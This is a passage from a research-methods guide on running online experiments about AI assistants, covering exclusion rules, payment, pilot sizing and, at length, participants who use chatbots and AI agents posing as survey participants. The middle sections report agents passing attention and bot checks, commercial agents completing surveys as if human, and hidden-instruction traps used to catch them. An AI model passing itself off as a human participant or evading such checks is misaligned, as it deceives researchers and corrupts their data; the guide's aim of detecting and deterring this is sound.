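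The researchers had registered two alternatives to the main exclusion rule, one that kept all 3,845 people and one that also dropped seven who needed a second try at the audio check. Under the main rule, outrage reduced the congresswoman's perceived warmth by 0.268 points more than the congressman's. The difference was 0.251 points with everyone included and 0.264 under the strictest rule. The paper's conclusions about this experiment were the same under all three rules.

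The paper also gives the number of people in each condition, so a reader can check whether exclusions were uneven. The strictest rule removed between 4.7% and 8.8% of the people in each of the eight conditions, a spread that chance could easily produce. However, the counts include only people who completed the survey, so a reader can't tell whether more people abandoned one version of the video than another.

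The first experiment was less tidy. A small opening run showed that attentive people often answered the factual question in the attention check and missed the instruction inside it. The researchers relaxed the rule before the full launch and before estimating any effects, and logged the change. The outcome below is how much more a split screen lowered the perceived competence of a congresswoman than of a congressman:

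| Rule | People kept | Estimated difference | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed rule, used for the main result | 2,619 | 0.096 | 0.041 |
| Original strict rule | 1,961 | 0.099 | 0.054 |
| No exclusions | 2,731 | 0.100 | 0.032 |

The estimate hardly moves, but the strict rule discards 28% of the sample and pushes the p-value above the usual 0.05 threshold. Someone who picked a rule after seeing these numbers could choose whether the result was significant, so the rule belongs in the preregistration.

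### A rule loosened for one condition

Jeboda and colleagues had a harder problem with the recall question that so many of their participants missed. Their chatbot talked with White Americans about Latin American immigrants. Depending on the condition, it stressed a common American identity, a dual identity (American and Latin American) or separate identities, or it talked about technology. Participants had to pick which of these four themes the chatbot had mostly discussed, and the researchers had preregistered a plan to exclude everyone who chose incorrectly.

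| Condition | Failed under the preregistered rule | Failed under the rule used |
|---|---|---|
| Technology (control) | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Separate identities | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Dual identity | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| Common identity | 65.2% | 34.8% |

Two people who did not know the assigned conditions then read the conversations and sorted them by theme. They placed 97.6% of the common-identity conversations in the right category, so the chatbot had followed its instructions. Many participants had mistaken "common identity" for "dual identity", so the researchers accepted either answer in the common-identity condition. They still excluded participants in the dual-identity condition who made the opposite mistake.

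The looser rule kept about 60 more people in the analysis, but it did not make the comparison fair. The analysis included 98% of the control group and only 65% of the common-identity group. People who recognised a message about shared identity may have been more sympathetic to immigrants from the start. That alone could have raised their willingness to act on immigrants' behalf, which was 0.40 points higher than in the control group on a seven-point scale (p = 0.032). Bounds like those described above would require trimming more than a third of the control group, so they would be too wide to be informative.

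Jeboda and colleagues disclosed the change and repeated the analysis under the original rule, with 597 people instead of 658. Three findings changed. In one, the link between seeing immigrants as a separate group and being less willing to act for them was no longer significant. That link was central to the paper's explanation of how the conversations worked.

Both versions exclude far more people from one condition than from another. Based on the failure rates, roughly 800 people had been assigned, which matches the sample size set by the preregistered power analysis. Analyzing all of them would have preserved the random assignment. The coded transcripts supported doing so, because they had already shown that nearly everyone received the intended conversation.

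### Excluding data and refusing payment

Researchers need much stronger evidence to refuse someone payment than to exclude their data. Excluding data means recruiting a replacement, while refusing payment takes away the participant's fee and lowers their approval rate, which can keep them out of later studies. Prolific points out that real people skip whatever seems unnecessary to read, and that this doesn't by itself mean their data are bad.

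In the running example, the researcher has to pay everyone who finishes, even those who were inattentive. Prolific lets researchers reject a submission to a 15-minute study for inattention only if the participant fails two attention checks of a permitted type, and this study has only one such check.

In *Quality control questions on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk)*, Agley, Xiao and colleagues (2021) paid $1.10 only to people who passed their checks. The consent form warned people that the survey might screen them out, and told them to return the task in that case to avoid a rejection. All the checks came in the first section, so nobody filled in the main questionnaire without being paid. About 295 of the 1,415 people who submitted a survey had failed. If a study won't pay people who fail, this is a reasonable way to limit the harm to them.

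A participant flow table keeps these decisions visible. For the running example, it might look like this:

| Stage | Answer alone | With counter-argument | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave consent | – | – | 250 |
| Left before assignment | – | – | 4 |
| Failed the quiz twice and returned the study | – | – | 12 |
| Failed the instructed item | – | – | 22 |
| Assigned to a condition | 103 | 109 | 212 |
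| Left before finishing | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Finished and entered the main analysis | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Of these, failed an easy task item | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| Secondary analysis without those 17 | 94 | 89 | 183 |

The 22 people who failed the instructed item finished the study but did not fill a place in any batch, so the researcher paid 222 people in full. The researcher assigned more people to the counter-argument condition to replace those who left.

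The table also shows the uneven dropout that refilling would otherwise hide. Nine of 109 people dropped out of the condition with counter-arguments, compared with three of 103 in the condition without them. The gap could be chance, but the researcher should add those 12 people's unfinished judgements to the analysis to see whether the result changes. Readers can also calculate bounds from the table by trimming about nine scores from the condition without counter-arguments and three from the other.

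## Participants who use chatbots, and software posing as participants

Passing an attention check no longer shows that a person gave the answers. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent, software that can fill in a survey by itself, and it passed 99.8% of the attention checks it was given. Prolific now cites that figure in *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* to warn researchers that such checks are no defence against AI.

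Westwood's result left open how often real participants do this. It also covers only one of three situations, which Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, say researchers often confuse:

- A person takes the study but asks a chatbot for some of the answers.
- A person signs up, then gives the study's link to an agent, which completes the whole session.
- An agent runs its own account on the platform, and finds and completes studies with nobody involved.

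Running an agent this way is much harder than giving it a link, because the account has to pass the platform's identity checks and build a believable history over many studies.

### Why outside AI does more damage in a study of AI

In the running example, suppose a tenth of the participants in each condition ask their own chatbot every question, and it is right 95% of the time. They would catch 95% of the assistant's mistakes in either condition. Without counter-arguments, the share of mistakes caught by all participants would rise from 30% to 36.5%. With counter-arguments, it would rise from 60% to 63.5%, so the difference between conditions would shrink from 30 percentage points to 27.

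Participants who accept every answer would shrink the difference by the same amount but would make people look worse at catching mistakes. Participants who secretly use chatbots make people look better at it, so a researcher might underestimate how much protection users need from an assistant's errors.

The bias gets worse if people in one condition are more likely to consult a chatbot. People who see only the assistant's answer have more reason to want a second opinion than people who also see counter-arguments. If 10% of the first group and 2% of the second consulted a chatbot, overall accuracy would be 77.0% without counter-arguments and 75.4% with them. Counter-arguments would appear to lower accuracy slightly, even though true accuracy is 75% in both conditions.

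Studies that compare people who have a chatbot with people who don't are the most vulnerable to undisclosed chatbot use. If a fifth of the unaided group secretly uses an equally good chatbot, the measured benefit falls by a fifth.

When an agent completes the whole session, the study records how one AI system judges another. Someone who ran 20 accounts would fill 20 places with answers from the same model, which would tend to repeat the same mistakes. The sample would contain far fewer independent judgements than its size suggests.

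### How many people consult a chatbot

The most direct evidence comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They collected ChatGPT histories and Prolific records from 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched the two by time. The records covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had supplied at least part of an answer in 7,100 of them (1.0%), and this rate did not detectably rise.

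Although 68% of the group had used ChatGPT on at least one study, 21 people (5%) accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Without them, the rate of assisted submissions would have been 0.4%. Just over half of the assisted submissions included help with multiple-choice questions, ratings or other fixed formats, so the running example's two-choice format doesn't prevent such help.

The true rate for Prolific could be higher than 1%. About three-quarters of the group also used other AI services, for which Sehgal and colleagues had no records, and people who rely heavily on AI may be less willing to share their chats. The rate could also be lower, because everyone in the group used ChatGPT weekly, compared with about 63% of the Prolific members the researchers surveyed separately.

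Other estimates are much higher, and the task explains a lot of the gap. For *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues asked 168 Prolific members in July 2023 to summarise medical abstracts, with no instructions about AI. Using a program trained to recognise AI-written text, they estimated that about a third of the summaries were AI-written. Slightly earlier, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) had estimated 33 to 46% for the same kind of task on MTurk. Summarising is tedious for people and easy for chatbots, so these figures don't apply to a study where people click one of two buttons.

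Some estimates cover people who have *ever* used AI on a study, so researchers can learn little from them about any one dataset. Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, reported that a third of online survey takers said they had used tools like ChatGPT to answer questions. When Sehgal and colleagues asked a new sample in July 2026 whether they had used AI to help complete a Prolific study, 11% said yes. An indirect method, in which people report only how many statements on a list are true of them, gave 14%. The difference was not significant, so there was no clear sign that people hid their use when asked directly.

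Estimates of AI use also depend on the detection method. In a second experiment, Veselovsky and colleagues applied three methods to the same group of about 80 people, who were free to use AI. The program estimated that 27.6% had used it, 15.8% admitted to it, and 10.9% left strong evidence, such as finishing impossibly fast or pasting in stray text from ChatGPT's web page.

Looser signs of chatbot use can give much higher estimates. In a Prolific pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. People copy and paste for many reasons, so that figure is at best an upper limit on the share who used a chatbot.

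Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, used a stricter method, recording keystrokes in three Prolific studies with 928 participants. Software flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer, and the researchers checked by hand whether the person could have typed it. About 9% of participants could not have, even though the studies had tried to deter AI use. Some of them may have copied from a source other than a chatbot. The 9% scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the other participants. In simulations, this much undetected use shrank effects by 10% and raised the required sample size by up to 30%.

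In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), the platform made the biggest difference to how many participants appeared to use AI. Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in summer 2025, and flagged people for suspicious copying and pasting or for admitting they had used AI. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of 49 on MTurk. The Prolific figure is only four people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 19%. On MTurk, 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that a few operators were running many accounts.

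Amazon Mechanical Turk closed permanently on September 30, 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, 2026), so its rates are still useful for judging older studies but not for choosing a platform.

For the running example on Prolific, it seems reasonable to expect between 1% and 9% of participants to use a chatbot, or about 2 to 20 of the 222 people who complete it. The task involves no writing, which should keep the rate down. But a chatbot can answer a question about Rome and New York in seconds, and a bonus for accuracy would give participants more reason to use one.

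### How many participants are software

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) ran the same survey on seven platforms. They also gave it to 211 people in person to find out how often humans fail tests meant to catch AI. Of 12 tests, they kept five that almost everyone surveyed in person passed and many AI agents failed. One test flagged typing that was unnaturally fast, even or sparse. They counted anyone who failed at least one of the five as possible AI.

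| Source | People | Failed at least one of five tests | Failed the typing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% | 0% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% | 3.8% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% | 11.8% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% | 37.0% |

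These failure rates include some humans, since a person who looks up an answer or pastes one in can fail. Prolific's 6.0% was not significantly different from the in-person rate. If every agent fails and 2.4% of honest people do too, a 6.0% failure rate means that about 3.7% of participants were agents. This estimate may be slightly high, because Zhang and colleagues chose the five tests using the same 211 people, which tends to make the 2.4% too low. The Prolific figure doesn't support the claim in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026), a commentary on the study, that the whole range from 6 to 41% is evidence of AI bots on every major platform.

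Zhang and colleagues also show how this can distort research on attitudes to AI. They asked all participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the tests rated it 2.47 on average, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. On MTurk, excluding those who failed lowered the average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. Some of those who failed were probably people who use AI and sincerely approve of it, so software answering the question doesn't explain the whole gap.

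Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, reported lower figures. They recruited 5,200 people in 13 samples from ten platforms and used a tool that inspects the environment the survey runs in. The tool flagged 11 to 16% of responses on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform.

Even the MTurk responses may not have come from modern AI. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, they were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while the chatbots the researchers tested did better than humans on nearly all measures, so Gordon suspects the responses came from older, scripted bots. Fraudulent humans can also look like bots. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Leib Litman describes apparent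 bots who turned out to be people in other countries with little English, and reports finding MTurk accounts for sale on Facebook.

The two studies' results for Prolific, 6% and 1%, are closer than they look. Zhang and colleagues counted anyone who failed any of five tests, some of which a human could fail by using AI or pasting, whereas Gordon and colleagues' main test checked only for automation. Prolific's failure rate on Zhang and colleagues' typing test alone was 1.5%.

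Neither study can rule out agents good enough to pass every test. Zhang and colleagues had an expert build one with full knowledge of their tests, and it passed every test it faced. But it took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a human, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Tchernichovski and Jacoby point out that this financial deterrent depends on the price of running AI, which has been falling fast.

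### The dispute over how serious this is

Westwood's paper called AI a "potential existential threat" to online survey research, and the press repeated the warning in articles such as 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. In 2026, Westwood and Samuel Frederick audited a single platform, using typing speed and pasting to detect AI assistance. According to Sehgal and colleagues, Westwood and Frederick estimated AI assistance at 4.4% and projected that this could inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points.

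Rothschild and colleagues replied that a demonstration with one agent doesn't show that agents can keep accounts active on a platform that tracks people's devices and behaviour across studies. They also objected that Westwood and Frederick had apparently measured AI use without first trying any of the known ways to discourage it, so a typical careful study would have less of it. They complained that Westwood had withheld the agent's code, and that the audit did not include its questionnaire, sampling plan or analysis.

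Andrew Gordon and David Rothschild, who replied to Westwood, both have ties to Prolific. Gordon works for the company, and Rothschild used to advise it. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's work, rejected their reply in May 2026, and they posted it online as submitted. Prolific also funded Gordon and colleagues' study of ten platforms and built the detector it used. Retraction Watch reports that Westwood declined an invitation to join that study and objected that outside researchers can't check the detector. Each side has withheld something others would need to test its claims.

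The other large studies, by university teams, mostly support Rothschild and colleagues on agents. Zhang and colleagues found little sign of agents on Prolific, and concluded that its enrolment procedures seem to prevent anyone from launching many at once. The evidence on people who consult chatbots is more mixed. Sehgal and colleagues' 1% is less than a quarter of Westwood and Frederick's 4.4%. But Asher and colleagues found about 9% in studies that did try to deter AI use, so the usual precautions might not have lowered the 4.4% much.

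Gordon and colleagues found that ordinary differences in human data quality between types of platform were several times larger than the effects of agents or AI assistance, so calling the threat "existential" seems too strong for vetted platforms in late 2026. This average is less reassuring for studies of AI, because a small amount of outside help can change the quantity the researcher wants to measure.

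### Asking people not to use AI, and making it harder

Veselovsky and colleagues tested both approaches in July 2023 by randomly assigning 720 Prolific members to nine versions of the summarising task. These are the estimated rates of AI use, according to the program that recognises AI-written text:

| | No obstacle | Text shown as an image | Pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
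| Asked to use their own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Asked directly not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Averaged across the columns, the direct request lowered AI use by about 6 percentage points, while asking people to use their own words lowered it by only 2, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Each obstacle lowered it by 7 or 8 points. Combining a direct request with an obstacle cut it by over 40%.

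Prolific recommends telling people not to use AI and explaining why, and says this reduced use from 10.9% to 7.1%. Those numbers come from the same experiment, but they are based on the strictest of its three measures and on only two groups of about 80 people. With groups that small, the difference could be due to chance. Xu and Malkin explained to 50 Prolific members that they needed the opinions of real people, and asked them to agree not to use AI. They flagged nobody in this group, compared with 8% without the request, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

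Requests not to use AI may work better on agents. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three commercial agents to complete their survey. Google's Gemini refused every time. Anthropic's Claude completed the ordinary version in 17 of 30 attempts, but refused all 30 times when the survey included a request to answer without AI. Perplexity's agent completed the ordinary version 21 times and the version with the request seven times, and in all seven it selected the option saying that it could not promise to avoid AI. Newer agents may behave differently, and users can give them more elaborate instructions.

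Asking people not to use AI takes honest participants only a few seconds to read, but it may have a side effect. Among summaries that the program judged to be human, those from people directly told not to use AI included a smaller share of the abstract's key terms, by 6.2 percentage points. Some people may have worried about seeming too polished, or the program may have missed some AI summaries in the other groups.

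Blocking paste has clearer drawbacks. When Xu and Malkin tried it on MTurk, 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. In addition, 14% of responses arrived without any keystroke data, probably because people had disabled the survey's scripts. Blocking paste also removes one of the best clues that someone used AI, and it inconveniences people who draft their answers elsewhere. Showing text as an image causes problems for people who use screen readers, and current chatbots can read screenshots anyway.

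In a study with a live assistant, participants may need to paste questions into it, so blocking paste would change the behaviour under study. It is better to allow pasting and record it, as Xu and Malkin also recommend.

### Detecting AI use from behaviour

Typing records are the best-supported check. Nobody in Zhang and colleagues' in-person group failed the typing test, while all of the commercial agents failed it when given simple instructions. The test allowed for autocomplete and ordinary pasting. Prolific advises researchers not to add their own typing checks, because fast typists and people working from notes can trigger them. That is a reason to test a check on known humans first, as Zhang and colleagues did.

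Records of when people leave the survey's browser tab are much weaker evidence of AI use. In Xu and Malkin's data, frequent tab switching missed many suspected AI users and flagged many people who were not suspected. Completion time is no better. Suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, against six for everyone else, though the difference was not statistically significant. Yet *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of the researchers who had noticed AI use in their own studies named unusually fast completion as a sign of it.

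Keystroke records also intrude on participants' privacy. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* advises recording only patterns, such as whether someone typed or pasted, and never sensitive content. Xu and Malkin recorded what participants typed, but disclosed this in the consent form.

The running example involves only clicks, so there is no typing to examine. The researcher could add a short final question asking participants to explain their last judgement. A pasted explanation would be a warning sign, but a typed one would not show that the participant had judged the other 11 answers unaided.

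Prolific offers two automatic "authenticity checks" for studies in Qualtrics or Prolific's own task builder. The bot check, which looks for agents, caught all 125 agent-completed surveys in testing and wrongly flagged none of the 124 human-completed ones. With only 124 human surveys, the true false-positive rate could still be nearly 3%. Prolific advises against using the check in studies where participants need accessibility tools.

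The other check looks for people who use a chatbot to answer free-text questions. According to Prolific's *Introducing authenticity checks beta*, 98.7% of its flags are correct, and its false-positive rate is 0.6%. The first figure depends on how many people in the test were using AI. Suppose the check catches every AI user and wrongly flags 0.6% of everyone else:

| AI users per 1,000 people | AI users flagged | Honest people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
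|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 4 | 99% |
| 80 | 80 | 6 | 94% |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 63% |

To get the 98.7% figure, Prolific must have tested the check on data in which roughly 30% or more of the answers came from AI. At the 1% rate that Sehgal and colleagues observed, more than a third of the people it flagged would not have used AI. The check also can't detect AI use on fixed-format questions, which accounted for much of the assistance in Sehgal and colleagues' data, and it gives false alarms when a study asks people to paste text or switch tabs.

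Researchers can also hide an instruction in text that people can't see but software can read. Prolific says that this doesn't reliably separate people from AI and may catch people who use dark mode or assistive technology, but its source dates from 2020, before ChatGPT. Two of the five tests that worked for Zhang and colleagues were of this kind, and very few people tested in person failed them, so the method seems useful against agents. It doesn't catch someone who reads the question and types it into a chatbot. Collins and colleagues' strict quality checks included a hidden checkbox and mouse tracking.

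### Vetting people across studies

Because a few people account for most AI use, removing them would help more than improving the checks in any one study. Sehgal and colleagues recommend that platforms combine warning signs from many studies. Participants currently risk little by using AI. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions, almost the same rate as for unassisted ones. Among the assisted submissions with a payment decision, 60 came from studies whose instructions clearly banned AI, and all 60 were paid.

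A platform would have to use such records carefully. If a check wrongly flags 0.6% of honest submissions, and the errors are independent, someone who takes 100 studies has about a 45% chance of at least one false flag. Removing people after a single flag would therefore exclude many of the most active honest participants. A high rate of flags would be much stronger evidence than a single flag.

An individual researcher can do something similar with a paid screening study. Platforms could also tighten identity checks, but Tchernichovski and Jacoby warn that biometric checks would drive away undocumented workers, political minorities and others with reason to stay off a register. Online recruitment has made these groups easier to reach.

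### Telling participants what they may use

"Do not cheat" is useless as a rule when the study itself hands people an AI assistant. Participants need to know which tools are allowed, for which parts of the task, and why. For the running example, the page before the first question could read:

> Please judge each answer using only what you see on the screen. Do not search the web or ask ChatGPT, Gemini or any other AI tool. We want to know how people judge these answers without other help.

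If some AI use is acceptable, Velutharambath and colleagues recommend giving participants concrete examples of what is and isn't allowed, and asking them to disclose what they did. The instructions for a study with a live chatbot might read: "You may ask the assistant on this page anything you like. You may use a spellchecker or translate a word. Do not use any other AI tool, even to check the assistant." If participants may search the web, the rule has to cover the AI-written summaries that many search engines show above their results.

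Some studies should let participants use any tool. Bean and colleagues did this for their control group because they wanted to compare chatbots with what people would otherwise do at home. A new study with the same instruction would probably have more chatbot users in its control group than theirs did. The researcher would need to ask everyone in that group which tools they had used, or the comparison would be hard to interpret.

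At the end of the study, the researcher should ask whether participants used any AI, and promise that the answer won't affect their pay. Many who did will not admit it. In Veselovsky and colleagues' experiment, only 11 of the 31 people with strong evidence of AI use admitted it, and none of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants did. But the question is easy to add, and AI agents gave accurate answers surprisingly often. Perplexity's agent reported using AI in 27 of the 28 surveys it completed.

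Prolific does not accept any of these warning signs as grounds for refusing payment. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 39% of the researchers who had noticed AI use had rejected submissions because of it, often on evidence as weak as writing style. In the running example, the researcher should pay people flagged for AI use, keep them in the main analysis and exclude them only from the secondary one, just as for people who miss an easy task item.

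## Running pilots and deciding how large they should be

The plan for the running example contains several guesses: that the study takes 15 minutes, that one person in ten fails the checks, and that half of the questions are hard. A pilot lets the researcher replace these guesses with data and find faults while they are still easy to fix. The number of people needed depends on the pilot's purpose. A few colleagues can spot a confusing instruction, and about 25 paid participants give a rough idea of the study's length, but sorting 120 questions by difficulty would take about 200. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* recommends basing a pilot's size on its stated purpose instead of a general rule of thumb.

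Many researchers never state the purpose. *A tutorial on pilot studies*, which draws on experience of reviewing proposals for an ethics board, reports that most pilots have no clear objectives, no plan for analysing the data and no criteria for success. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Pilot Studies*, a guide from a network of researchers who run political experiments, suggests listing the questions in advance and reporting what each answer changed. For the running example, the list could include:

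| Question for the pilot | Result that would change the study | Change |
|---|---|---|
| How long does it take? | More than 17 minutes on average | Raise the pay or cut questions |
| Are the instructions clear? | More than one person in ten fails the quiz at the first attempt | Rewrite the instructions |
| Is there room for counter-arguments to help? | People catch over 90% of the mistakes without them | Choose harder questions |
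| Does the software record everything? | Any missing condition, batch or answer | Fix it and repeat the pilot |

### From colleagues to a full rehearsal

Researchers usually start by piloting a study with a few people they can talk to. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) asked four graduate students to compare three layouts for short scenarios about sharing chatbot data, and all four preferred plain text. *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies* (Méndez and Such, 2026) compared five ways of presenting a company's privacy policy. The researchers held two in-person pilot sessions, interviewed participants afterwards, then reworded some questions and cut others.

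These early testers are a poor guide to how long paid participants will take. Tran and colleagues estimated 10 to 15 minutes from internal tests, but most paid participants needed 16 to 24. Méndez and Such's in-person testers took 15 to 20 minutes, while a few of their first paid participants finished in four.

The next step is a small paid run, with perhaps 30 people, on the platform that the main study will use. It should include both conditions and end with an open question about anything confusing. If the researcher changes a lot afterwards, it makes sense to repeat the run.

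The last step is a full rehearsal. In the running example, this would take 60 people, three for each combination of batch and condition. The researcher pays them, applies the exclusion rule, downloads the data and runs the analysis code written for the main study. This can reveal, for example, that the data file doesn't record the order in which each person saw the options. Shuffling the condition labels before running the code keeps an early result from swaying the researcher, because the code still produces every table but the differences between conditions are meaningless.

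At about $3.90 per person, these 90 participants cost $351, compared with $866 for the main study. That is a lot for a pilot, but a main study that fails to record which condition each participant was in wastes the whole $866. The ethics board has to approve the pilot too, and *What is a pilot or feasibility study?* adds that participants should know they are in a pilot.

### How many people it takes to find a fault

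Suppose a fault affects a share p of participants, such as people whose browser hides the "Next" button. The chance that one person doesn't encounter it is 1 − p, so the chance that n people all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives the number of people needed to see the fault at least once with 95% confidence:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Share of participants affected | People needed |
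|---|---|
| 15% | 19 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

*A simple formula for the calculation of sample size in pilot studies* (2015) shows that a pilot needs 59 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a problem that affects 5% of participants. For rare problems, 3 divided by p is a good approximation of the number needed, where p is the proportion of participants affected. If 25 people finish a pilot without trouble, a problem could still affect up to about 11% of participants, at the same 95% confidence level.

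The n in the formula counts only people who could encounter the fault. If a fault occurs only with counter-arguments, all 59 people have to be in that condition. If one question's wording misleads a tenth of its readers, the researcher needs 29 answers to that question, which would take 290 people because each participant sees only a tenth of the questions. Having two colleagues proofread all 120 questions is much cheaper.

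A study can also have several faults. If ten independent faults each affect 5% of participants, a pilot with 59 people has only a 60% chance of revealing all ten, and a 95% chance requires 103 people. The researcher also has to notice the faults. People who misunderstand an instruction seldom report it, so the researcher should check quiz answers and the time spent on each page as well as the comments.

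### Two studies that changed after their pilots

Tran and colleagues ran four paid pilots on Connect before surveying 300 ChatGPT users. The first pilot compared scenarios with and without labels marking their parts. People found the unlabelled version slightly easier and finished it slightly faster. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the researchers chose that version. This was a reasonable use of weak evidence, because they had to choose one layout, and the wrong choice would do little harm if the two were nearly equal.

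In the second pilot, the researchers made all 25 participants spend at least five seconds on each scenario. The survey took noticeably longer and participants rated it lower. The researchers removed the wait and instead recorded completion times and reviewed unusually fast responses. The ratings recovered in later pilots.

With 30 scenarios, the forced waits could directly add at most two and a half minutes. Completion times in the main survey had a standard deviation of almost 13 minutes, so the averages of two groups of 25 could easily differ by more than two and a half minutes by chance. The pilot is therefore weak evidence of how much the wait slowed people down. It still gave a good reason to drop the wait, since participants disliked it and the time log could serve much the same purpose.

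The pilots also led Tran and colleagues to raise the pay from $3 to $4, which is an increase from $9 to $12 an hour for someone who takes 20 minutes. A pilot of 25 people is too small for setting pay precisely, because with completion times as variable as theirs, the average would be uncertain by about five minutes either way. In the running example, that is $1 per person at $12 an hour. The researcher can check the times again early in the main study and pay everyone a bonus if the estimate was too low.

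Méndez and Such ran three paid pilots on Prolific, each in response to what the previous one had shown:

| Pilot | People per condition | What they found | What they changed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | Some people finished in four minutes | Recorded the time of every response, reworded questions and cut the comprehension questions from ten to eight |
| Second | 10 | People took longer, but some still seemed to answer at random | Set minimum times for each section and warned people that careless responses would cost them their pay |
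| Third | 20 | Responses resembled those of the in-person testers | Rewrote two items in a questionnaire whose items did not agree well enough with each other |

They made several changes at once, so it's unclear from the pilots which one made people more careful. Researchers should also be cautious about copying the warning, because Prolific restricts the reasons for refusing payment.

Minimum times seemed to help here, although they had annoyed Tran and colleagues' participants. One likely reason is that Méndez and Such applied them to whole sections, while Tran and colleagues made participants wait on each of 30 short scenarios. This difference would be hard to predict without trying both.

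### How little a small pilot reveals about the pass rate

Suppose 23 of 25 people in a pilot pass the checks. The estimated pass rate is 92%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to 98%. To get 200 usable participants, the researcher might need to recruit as few as 205 people or as many as 267.

| Pilot result | 95% confidence interval | Recruits needed for 200 usable participants |
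|---|---|---|
| 23 of 25 pass | 75% to 98% | 205 to 267 |
| 46 of 50 pass | 81% to 97% | 207 to 247 |
| 92 of 100 pass | 85% to 96% | 209 to 236 |

A larger pilot is a poor way to reduce this uncertainty. Recruiting 267 people instead of 205 would cost about $242 more, while testing 100 people in the pilot instead of 25 would cost about $290 more. It is cheaper to budget for 267 and recruit in waves, stopping when every batch is full. The small pilot can still reveal a serious problem, such as a check that half of the participants fail.

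Méndez and Such allowed for losing 15 to 30% of participants, based on earlier research. They recruited 600 people and analysed 454, a loss of 24%, so the allowance was useful even though their last pilot had looked encouraging.

### Questions that are too easy or too hard

If people without counter-arguments already catch 95% of the assistant's mistakes, counter-arguments can add at most five percentage points. If the questions are so hard that everyone guesses, the study may not show a difference either. A small pilot can detect both problems because it combines answers to many questions. Thirty people in the running example would make 360 judgements, including 90 where the assistant's answer is wrong. Chang and colleagues, for example, found that a whole category of questions, college mathematics, was too hard for most people.

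Méndez and Such's results show that such a problem can remain after several pilots. Their participants judged whether statements about a privacy policy were true or false. On statements that required interpretation, people who had read OpenAI's policy were right 52 to 66% of the time, depending on the format, while guessing would give 50%. For TikTok's policy, the range was 86 to 92%. A better format could not have raised the TikTok scores much, and the OpenAI statements may have been too hard or ambiguous for any format to help much.

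Measuring the difficulty of each question takes far more people. The researcher also needs a separate run without the assistant, because the assistant's mistakes would make some questions look harder than they are. Suppose 60 people answer 12 questions each, which gives six answers per question, and they get easy questions right 85% of the time and hard ones 55%. If the researcher labels a question easy when at least five of its six answers are right, about a fifth of the labels will be wrong.

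A run with 200 people and 20 answers per question would mislabel only about 6% with a similar cut-off, but it would be as large as the main study. The smaller run is good enough for the running example because both conditions use the same batches.

### Estimating how much people vary

To plan the main sample, the researcher needs to know how much scores vary between people. A common rule of thumb is to pilot with 12 people per condition. In the running example, suppose the scores of the 24 pilot participants have a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. The true standard deviation could plausibly be from 13 to 24 points. The required sample is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so it could be 40% smaller than planned or twice as large.

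The 60 people in the rehearsal would narrow the range to about 14 to 21 points. It is safer to plan with a value near the top of that range, or to repeat the calculation with several values. Pilots that test a questionnaire's reliability usually need 30 to 50 people, according to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*.

### Why the pilot's effect should not set the sample size

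The difference between conditions in a pilot may be a poor basis for calculating how many people the main study needs. *How Much Should You Trust Your Power Calculation Results?* (Liu and Yamamoto, 2026) reviewed 580 political science preregistrations from 2024 that discussed their sample size. In 84 of them, the researchers had taken the expected effect from a pilot or an earlier study.

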